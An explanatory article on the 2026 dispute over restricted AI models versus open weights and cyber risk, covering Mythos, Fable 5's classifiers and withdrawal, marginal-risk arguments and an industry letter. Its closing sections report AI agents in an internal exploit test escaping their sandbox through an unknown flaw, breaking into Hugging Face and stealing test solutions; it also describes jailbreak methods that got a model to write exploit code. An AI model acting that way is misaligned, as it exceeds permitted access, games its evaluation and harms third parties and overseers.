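# Restricted AI models and open weights: the dispute over cyber risk and fearmongering

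## What open weights and restricted releases are, and how the dispute began

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run on their own computers and modify. Under a restricted release, the developer keeps the model on its own machines and lets only chosen users send it requests. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to release it to the public. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Chinese companies were meanwhile releasing increasingly capable open-weight models, and people in industry and government began to argue over whether a model with Mythos's abilities should ever be released with open weights.

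### Weights, open and closed

The model behind a chatbot consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights in tiny steps until the model predicts text, or completes tasks such as repairing code, more reliably. Nearly all of the model's abilities, including hacking, are stored in the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as the learned parameters that combine with a model's architecture to turn an input into an output. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and fills 1.56 terabytes.

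Anyone who has that file can run the model without any connection to the company that made it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on data they choose to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of the original training. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, the weights never leave the developer's control. Users send requests to servers that the developer runs or supervises, and receive only the answers.

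Anyone can download an open-weight model, but not everyone can run one at home. A model of one and a half terabytes needs a bank of specialised chips, so many users of the largest open-weight models rent access to them from hosting companies. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. A host can set its own rules, but a customer who dislikes them can move to another host or rent hardware and set up a private copy.

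Open weights also differ from open-source software, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A programmer can read an ordinary program's source code, see what each part does and rebuild the program from it, but can learn almost nothing by reading trillions of weights. The Open Source Initiative therefore counts an AI system as open source only if its developer releases the weights, the complete code that trained and runs the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Users must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. K3's licence does not meet this last condition, because companies that sell access to AI models and take in more than $20 million over twelve months must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot uses the term "open weight"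 in its own materials, as Willison observed, but the press often uses "open source", as Lv (2026) did in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The difference matters to the dispute because a familiar argument for open-source software, that many readers will spot its defects, applies only partly to open weights, which outsiders can test freely but cannot read as they would read code.

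### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose a manufacturer has sold the same front-door lock to a million homes, and the bolt slides back if someone lifts the handle while pushing a thin card into the frame. That defect is a vulnerability, and it exists from the day of sale even if nobody has noticed it. A method that reliably uses the defect to open the door is an exploit. A new part that fixes the defect is a patch. Each house remains vulnerable until its owner installs the part, and a burglar who compares the new part with the old one may work out what was wrong.

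Flaws in software can let an attacker break into computers anywhere in the world from one desk. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists a flaw that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also combined several vulnerabilities in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Flaws that the software's own developers do not yet know about are called "zero-days". The maintainers patched the flaws in both systems after Anthropic reported them.

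Defenders and attackers must both start by finding a flaw. Defenders then write a patch and attackers write an exploit, though defenders often build exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real. A developer therefore cannot easily remove a model's dangerous skills and keep the useful ones, but it can try to control who uses these skills and when.

### Safeguards that depend on control of access

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the weights, so downloaded copies also refuse such requests. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, notes that users can get around built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model or by jailbreaking it, which means wording prompts to trick it into answering requests it should refuse. The report adds that nobody can recall weights after their release.

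Other safeguards sit outside the weights, and a person running a private copy can leave them out. In Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic put on general sale in June 2026, smaller AI systems called classifiers watch each exchange and block requests that look like an attempt to attack software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a prompt that slips slightly past the boundary will probably still be harmless. A blocked request goes to a weaker model instead. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can look for patterns of misuse, a policy that it admits is a drawback with customers.

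OpenAI puts more weight on who is asking. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a scheme in which people who verify their identity as security professionals get fewer refusals, and those in the highest tiers can use more permissive models. The company may limit arrangements in which it keeps no record of use, because it can't see what those customers are doing.

A developer that controls access can also repair its safeguards after release, ban an abusive user or switch the model off. These controls don't make a closed model secure. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that someone would probably find a "universal" jailbreak eventually, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Access restrictions can also fail, and Nature's *Too dangerous to release* mentions reports that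 unauthorised people had already got into Mythos. The developer of a closed model can still notice trouble and respond to it, but it largely loses that ability if it publishes the weights.

### The events of 2026

Developers had withheld models before. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a cut-down version of GPT-2, citing fears of misuse, and it gave full access that November. This was a staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. GPT-2 could do little more than complete rudimentary sentences, as Nature recalled, so the episode is only a loose precedent for what followed.

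Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, the programme through which it would share the model. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. At launch, Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long to people with no commitment to using them safely, and it wanted defenders to be able to use them before attackers could use them without safeguards. It said it aimed to offer models of this class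 at scale once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

OpenAI followed on 14 April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. At first, only vetted security firms, organisations and researchers could use it. But OpenAI took a different position on who should qualify. It said it did not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and it planned to extend its wider access scheme to thousands of verified individuals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a successor on 7 May, again in limited preview. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, told Nature that she expected Anthropic's decision to be "the first in a series rather than a one-off".

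On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with the classifiers in place. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch, reports that the classifiers also covered biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

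Fable 5 stayed on sale for three days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before the company could export or transfer either model, or provide it to any foreign person anywhere in the world (law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Since the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for all customers. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government did not publish it (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026), so the public account of the government's reasons comes mostly from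 Anthropic.

In that account, researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Several, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed nothing unique to Mythos.

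The government began restoring access on 26 June, when it approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. Anthropic also committed to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, take part in joint research, and work towards a common, voluntary industry standard. It described these commitments as partly a continuation of existing work and partly its own new proposals.

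While both models were unavailable, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June. Three days later it published the full weights under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, as Willison reported in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). The model led all other open-weight models on a widely used index of general ability, though it did not match Fable 5. Z.ai cited the American order as proof that customers could not rely on American models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Because the dates coincided, the two stories became linked. Axios, in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, discussed the administration's indecision over Fable 5 alongside GLM-5.2, which drew comparisons with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still on sale.

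Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it held back the weights for about two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's hacking skill. It published them on 28 August. On 6 October, Anthropic turned restricted access into a standing programme with three tiers. Qualifying security professionals can apply, and Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one of the tiers.

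### Three positions

Critics of the alarm, including the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argue that talk of everyone having Mythos-like models exaggerates the danger of open weights and invites bans that would do more harm than the models. Supporters of open weights, including the companies that signed an industry letter in July, argue that wide access makes AI and software safer because many independent people can examine the models and use them to defend themselves. They also argue that it keeps power from concentrating in a few firms. Others, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, see publication as a lasting risk. They argue that publishing the weights of a model with strong hacking skills would permanently give attackers those skills, because no one can withdraw a file that thousands of people have copied.

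These positions do not correspond exactly to support for or opposition to a ban. In his reply to the industry letter, quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Amodei wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". A company can withhold its own model, and a government can order a closed model off the market or forbid the publication of weights. A person can consistently accept one of these restrictions and reject another. The Next Web accused Anthropic of arguing in June, when its own product was at stake, that restriction is futile if other models can do the same. But it conceded that asking to keep selling a model one controls is different from asking to give its weights away.

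Much of the dispute is over how far Mythos Preview went beyond earlier models, which outsiders without access could not easily check. People also disagree about the lag between closed and open-weight models, meaning how many months ago the best closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, was already reporting fears in April that open-weight models might come close to Mythos within six months. To some, a short lag makes restriction look pointless. Others think it makes each month of head start more valuable, provided that defenders use the time to write patches and get them installed.

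The dispute is also about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. In June, Anthropic tested one jailbreak of a closed model and found almost no marginal risk, but that result doesn't show how much risk the full weights of a stronger model would add. People also disagree about how restriction affects open-weight developers, who may learn less from rivals' models if they cannot use them. Policy depends on the answers. Governments could leave publication alone, require tests or a delay before it, or forbid it for models above some level of skill.

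## The argument that alarm about open weights is fearmongering

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, published *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* on 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fear had already spread among people who follow AI that someone would publish an open-weight model as good as Mythos before the world had repaired its software, and that many different attackers would then use it. Lambert accepted that the abilities Anthropic described were very strong. He objected that people were basing one broad policy against open models on a set of unknowns, and that the policy could make computer systems less secure.

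### Two errors and three ingredients

Lambert accused the alarmed side of two errors, one of which is treating the gap between open and closed models as fixed. Someone who believes that open models trail by nine months may count from April 2026 and expect an open model as capable as Mythos in January 2027. Lambert expected the best open models to fall further behind in general ability, which would push that date back. He also called the existing delay, which he put at 6 to 18 months, a blessing, because it lets people see what the strongest models do before anyone can download equally capable ones.

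Lambert's first premise is weakest for hacking, the skill in dispute, and he was much less sure that his reasoning applied there. Skill in medicine or law depends on knowledge that is hard to collect, but he guessed that a model could learn most of what hacking requires by becoming extremely good at code, which is plentiful on public sites such as GitHub. Open-weight developers might therefore keep up in hacking even if they fell behind in other fields. He did not know how much specialist expertise Anthropic had put into Mythos, which he named as a large source of his uncertainty.

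The other error is to treat a specific danger as a reason to condemn open weights in general. A model's ability to write working exploits is a reason to worry about models with that skill, and Lambert wanted fears about open models to stay that specific. This objection doesn't depend on any forecast about the gap, but it applies only to people who want to restrict open weights in general, not to those who propose a rule for models above a stated level of hacking skill.

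Lambert then argued that an attacker would need more than the weights to use a model like Mythos. The attacker would also need a harness, the software around a model that lets it run programs, read files and check its own results. Anthropic's Claude Code is one example, and Lambert thought Mythos very likely had a harness with innovations of its own. The attacker would also need computing power, and software to run the model on it.

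Lambert made a chain of guesses to show the scale of the computing power involved. Estimates at the time put the leading closed models at 3 to 5 trillion parameters and the largest open ones at about 1 trillion. Anthropic was charging five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its Opus model, and Lambert supposed this was because Mythos was both larger, perhaps twice the size of Opus, and much less efficient to run. A model of 8 trillion parameters would need on the order of 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing something like $10,000 a day, and might still answer slowly. Lambert said twice that these figures were only illustrative and that nobody should base policy on them.

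He concluded that a published Mythos would give the best attackers better tools but would not be "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". The estimate supports his point about teenagers. It is less reassuring about a government or a rich criminal group, which could afford $10,000 a day. Lambert also assumed a model with about three times as many parameters as Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model of the following summer. Attackers can rent chips and write their own harness, but they cannot replace weights that a developer has kept private. The need for all three ingredients is therefore a reason to expect fewer attackers, but publication would still remove the hardest obstacle to get around.

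Lambert conceded that the risk people saw in GPT-4 had been more hypothetical, while the weakness of the world's digital infrastructure is real and present. He allowed that hacking might be a red line, making it "morally grey" to release open-weight text models above some level of ability. He did not know how much defenders could repair with a few months of private access to Mythos, or which flaws nobody would ever fix. He still thought it too soon to treat any of this as a general reason to stop work on open models, partly because few outsiders could test Mythos, and strong open models just below its level would make the danger easier to assess. He asked for research on whether open models really keep up in hacking, what Mythos and Project Glasswing do for security, and, if open models do keep up and the defensive gains are weak, how to monitor and perhaps regulate that narrow skill.

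### The alarms of 2019 and 2023

"We've been here before," Lambert wrote, pointing to GPT-2 and GPT-4. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI described GPT-2 as a model of 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs, though it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time even on familiar subjects. OpenAI thought people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It withheld the full model, but called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

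The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released in February was 8% of the full model's size, MIT Technology Review reported, and larger versions followed in May and August. Each release gave OpenAI some evidence. In August it reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select the samples. OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. The survey results made the company more cautious, and it expected the problems to grow with larger models.

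When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code to do it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that fine-tuning could make the model produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, so misuse was possible even if nobody had detected it. OpenAI added that it could not be aware of every threat. Because the public had access only to the smaller versions during those nine months, the finding doesn't show whether the full model was harmless or the caution had worked.

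Both sides now agree that GPT-2 was harmless. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who strongly supported Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, wrote in *Claude Mythos #2* that GPT-2 had proved harmless and pretty useless. But he argued that the worry had been reasonable, because nobody knew what the first model of its kind could do, OpenAI had said only that it might be dangerous, and no established product depended on a quick release. He objected to the idea that people who warn of a danger and turn out to be wrong may never give another warning.

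GPT-4 is a different sort of precedent, because OpenAI did not publish its weights. The fear in 2023 was about what would happen once other developers published models as strong. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) discussed disinformation on social media, targeted scam emails and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Others worried about biological weapons. Gopal and colleagues found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) replied that the same information was already on the internet. It cited two studies, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, which found that language models did not significantly improve access to this information compared with the internet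 alone. It added that information might not be the main obstacle to a biological attack.

Developers went on to publish stronger models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models performed comparably to the leading closed models of their time. Lambert writes that both waves of fear "came and went". That is a fair account of the fear that a downloadable model at GPT-4's level would be a disaster, but a less fair one of the fear of cyberattacks, which were on the 2023 list and are the subject of the 2026 alarm. The warning about cyberattacks may have been early rather than false, and there is no way to tell which until the danger arrives.

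One fear about open weights came true. Kapoor and colleagues found that people had used open image models to make vast numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. Image-editing software had made this possible for decades, but a model fine-tuned to depict a particular person makes it easy for a novice. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, and their safeguards are easy to bypass. Lambert concedes the point and describes image models as well past their first red line. He thinks disinformation turned out differently because it had other bottlenecks. If he is right, these cases are a reason to ask whether a model supplies what would-be abusers lack. Spammers could already write the kind of text GPT-2 produced, but few people can produce the working exploits that Mythos offers attackers.

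Past false alarms are some evidence against later warnings, because nobody could test the warnings if failures never counted against them. A government that had responded to the fears of 2019 or 2023 with a general ban would have given up years of open research for little protection. But GPT-2's harmlessness shows only that the dangerous level, if there is one, lies above GPT-2. The kind of evidence has also changed. In 2019 OpenAI inferred a danger from samples of text, whereas in 2026 the maintainers of widely used software had already patched flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The history therefore supports Lambert's case against general bans better than it supports doubt about this particular danger.

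### Marginal risk

People who reply that the information was already on the internet are applying the standard of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues define this as the risk of intentional misuse that open models add beyond that of closed models and older technology. An open model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk if every library has a book on the subject.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating the added risk from open models. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The next two steps are to describe how large the risk already is without open models and what defences exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against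 these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six, on its own, showed an added risk, but did not say that the studies were wrong.

They also examined one cyber threat, the automated discovery of vulnerabilities, and judged the marginal risk low as of February 2024. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models, and attackers already had fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks. Closed models offered limited protection, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. Defenders could also use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

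That result rested on three stated assumptions: defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools for finding flaws, they would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Mythos calls the third into question, and an open-weight model of the same strength would call the first into question. The analysis also covered only finding flaws. The paper said that creating malware needed a separate assessment, and the same presumably goes for writing exploits, where Anthropic reported some of Mythos's most striking results. The 2024 analysis would have to be redone before its low estimate could be applied to 2026.

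The answer also depends on what one compares a release with. In April 2026 some people held that models already on sale were dangerous enough. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) raised the possibility that the real risks already existed, and Dawid Moczadło, whom Mowshowitz quoted, reported using GPT-5.4 and Opus to autonomously find unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. On that view, an open Mythos would add less risk than it seems to. But if no public model can match Mythos, an equally capable open-weight model would add a great deal of risk, especially while Anthropic kept Mythos restricted. The same open release would add less once a company sold a similar model to everyone, with safeguards that some users get past. One company can therefore raise the marginal risk of another company's open release by restricting its own model.

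Comparing each release with the one before also misses how small increases in risk can add up to a large one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. In an invented example, if each of ten releases added 5% to the risk that existed just before it, the risk after the tenth would be 63% above its starting point.

Developers of closed models have adopted the standard too. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers compared the model with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they wrote that they emphasized this comparison more than in earlier releases because they could do little to intervene once the weights were out. Most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI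 Risk Management Framework* (November 2026). A comparison made on release day can also become outdated, since users may later fine-tune the model and weaken its protections further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) lists the size of the added risk among the things that remain unclear, so the evidence doesn't support either confident alarm or confident reassurance.

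### From April to July

Lambert's argument changed after the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market. A week after that order, Lambert and Xu (2026) made their case to general readers in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, which they published on their own platforms because the media outlets they approached had turned it down. On 12 July, Lambert (2026) wrote in *6 months to live for open models* that earlier waves of hostility to open models had been talk, but that the government had now shown it would act against closed models of similar ability, and that it could do the same to open ones.

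He predicted that within six months, by mid-January 2027, the United States would probably ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model meaningfully above the level of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He cited reports that the White House was discussing an executive order, while noting that there was no official information. He thought the order would probably cover only Chinese models and government use, but feared it would be a first step. Developers have continued to publish models, including Moonshot's K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and on 2 December Lambert's *Interconnects* podcast discussed Ergo, a new open model from Amazon.

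The July essay also contains his best-known argument against a ban. An American law binds people in the United States, but unless China bans the same model, criminals can still easily download its weights. The ban would then take the model away from companies that obey the law without stopping attackers from using it. In *Open models recap*, a podcast recorded later that month, Lambert and Brand gave an example. When the AI company Hugging Face tried to analyse an attack on its own systems, the safeguards on GPT and Claude blocked the work, so its staff used a GLM model instead. Lambert thought that only a global agreement could limit open models, and that no such agreement was close.

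The argument that a ban would be futile works well against a ban on using or importing models that a foreign company has already published, and in July the strongest open models were Chinese. It works less well against a rule that stops an American developer from publishing a model that has no equal elsewhere, because the release itself would give attackers the weights. The argument doesn't show that the models are safe, so people who took the threat very seriously could agree with it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer thought it possible to confine these abilities to benign users.

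Lambert's own premises had changed by then. In April he had expected open models to fall behind. In July he called it an "inevitable truth" that one would soon reach the level of Mythos, and he told Brand that the gap seemed to be narrowing, contrary to his prediction. That made the alarmed side's timetable more plausible. His emphasis had also moved from how few attackers could run such a model to the immediate access bad actors would have to it. The two claims are compatible, since anyone can download a file that few can afford to run. But his case now rested more on the difficulty of stopping open models and the insecurity of closed ones than on any delay in the danger.

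### Who was asking for limits

Lambert's April essay names nobody who had proposed a ban. The public warnings that month were mostly narrower than the position he attacked. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quoted, estimated that an open-weight release of Mythos would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with a substantial chance of about a trillion. Greenblatt called this a low-confidence, non-expert view, rejected the idea that huge damage would follow within days, and attached no policy proposal to the forecast. Mowshowitz wanted export controls on chips, transparency rules and a head start for defenders. He thought that nobody could hold back such abilities indefinitely without an aggressive pause, and he did not expect one.

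Others wanted limits on all dangerous models, whether or not their weights are open. Mowshowitz reported that the policy analyst Pete Wildeford thought requiring approval for the release of sufficiently powerful models could be a good step. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie (2026) wrote that a technology able to find thousands of exploitable flaws "should not be governed solely by the internal judgment of its creators". They were referring to Anthropic, and they objected as much to a company's power to withhold a model as to its power to release one. Just Security argued that safeguards can work only if they cover every model that gains dangerous abilities, including Chinese open-source models. In June the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) wrote that restraint by closed developers holds only until open models catch up.

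None of these writers called for a general ban on open weights, so it is wrong to accuse them of treating a specific danger as a case against all open models. Lambert's worry still has some basis, because users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. A seemingly neutral rule that every dangerous model must keep effective safeguards might therefore prohibit all open releases above some level of ability. Lambert had himself allowed that such a level might exist, so he could more easily object to where others set the limit, or to who set it, than to having a limit at all.

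In July Lambert did name an opponent, Anthropic, which was accusing Chinese companies of distilling its models and urging the government to respond. He saw commercial advantage in Anthropic's campaign and wrote that the company was "effectively" asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States. He was describing what he thought would follow from Anthropic's proposals, and Amodei rejected the description two weeks later. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wrote that protectionist bans would not address his most serious security concerns. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Anthropic had by then become the most prominent company not to join the industry's campaign for open weights.

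In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, made a complaint similar to Lambert's, criticising an instinct to see open development as inherently risky. It agreed that open models carry risks, as closed ones do, but asked whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can easily use it.

The critics had better reason to fear that the government would restrict open weights than to claim that the writers who had raised the alarm wanted a general ban. Willison read the industry's July letter as an attempt to counter any instinct in Washington to ban or limit open weights, and he thought the concern reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5. According to press coverage that Lambert quoted, officials had already faced the question in June at a meeting about the government's new programme for advanced models. A representative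 of Reflection AI, an American company that plans to publish open models, argued there for exemptions based on what a model can do.

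## The argument that open weights improve security and spread power

Lambert mostly argued that limits on open weights would fail or do harm. Many companies and researchers go further and argue that open weights make software and AI safer and stop a few firms from controlling the technology. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations made this argument to Washington in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Officials were then debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, according to *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

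### The signatories and their interests

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, launched the letter with his first post on X. The other original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the security company CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share open models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading sellers of closed models, were not among them. TechRadar reported that OpenAI added its name soon after the launch, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google had joined by the end of the weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX and Interconnects AI, but still not Anthropic.

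Many of the signatories stand to profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, and Meta and Mistral build open models, as The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out. In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026) announced the purchase in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, where he repeated the letter's argument and said he had coauthored the letter.

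Companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American companies like his own from competition, but said this had "never been my goal", Axios reported. Since both sides have a financial interest, the signatories' interests are a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them. OpenAI and Google appear to have signed against their own interest, though they gave up little by signing because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish weights.

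### Access, competition and control

Much of the letter is about economics. A start-up or university can build on a downloaded model without paying to train one or using an expensive frontier model (one of the most capable available) for every small task. The signatories also expect competition to spread beyond model developers to the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. Customers gain control because they can keep their data in-house, adapt a model to their work and avoid dependence on one supplier.

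Customers had a practical reason to want that control after June, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5. Every business that relied on it lost access at once, while anyone with a downloaded model could carry on. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), a commentary from an American foreign policy think tank, extended the point to countries. It argued that governments building on American closed models now know Washington can withdraw them, and may choose Chinese models instead. It also argued that poorer countries can adapt open models cheaply to their own needs and cultures.

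Amodei agreed that open models can widen access, competition and customer control. These benefits are a strong argument against a general ban, but a weaker one against restricting only models with Mythos's hacking skill. The signatories recommend cheap, specialised models for most work and want to reserve the strongest for "genuine frontier problems". A farm that uses AI to plan its planting loses nothing if the model can't write exploits. A narrow restriction would do more harm if Lambert is right that hacking skill comes largely from coding skill, because it might then also cover models that companies want for programming.

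### The attack on Hugging Face

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. Eight days before the letter appeared, Hugging Face disclosed an attack that became the best-known example for this argument.

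In July an AI agent, a model set up to carry out long tasks by itself, broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software the company uses to process its users' datasets. This let the agent run commands on one of the company's machines. It then collected passwords and digital keys and moved into other parts of the network. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion.

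The staff had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to frontier models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, find which credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company.

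Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July. In the summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company said that GLM-5.2 had also helped it decipher most of the code the agent had encrypted. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the models that had refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, although Lambert had also mentioned GPT.

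Hugging Face did not at first know who had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse and left out the classifiers that guard its public products. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an intermediary program. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test and broke in to steal them.

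OpenAI published a fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal research model, similar in scale to its public GPT-5.6 Sol, had done most of the damage. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Many agents tried increasingly risky methods instead of giving up. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a related test.

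### What the attack is evidence for

The attack is good evidence that safeguards on a closed model can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency, while the attacker faces no such obstacle. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide published on the company's website four days after the disclosure, explains how to do so. But Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

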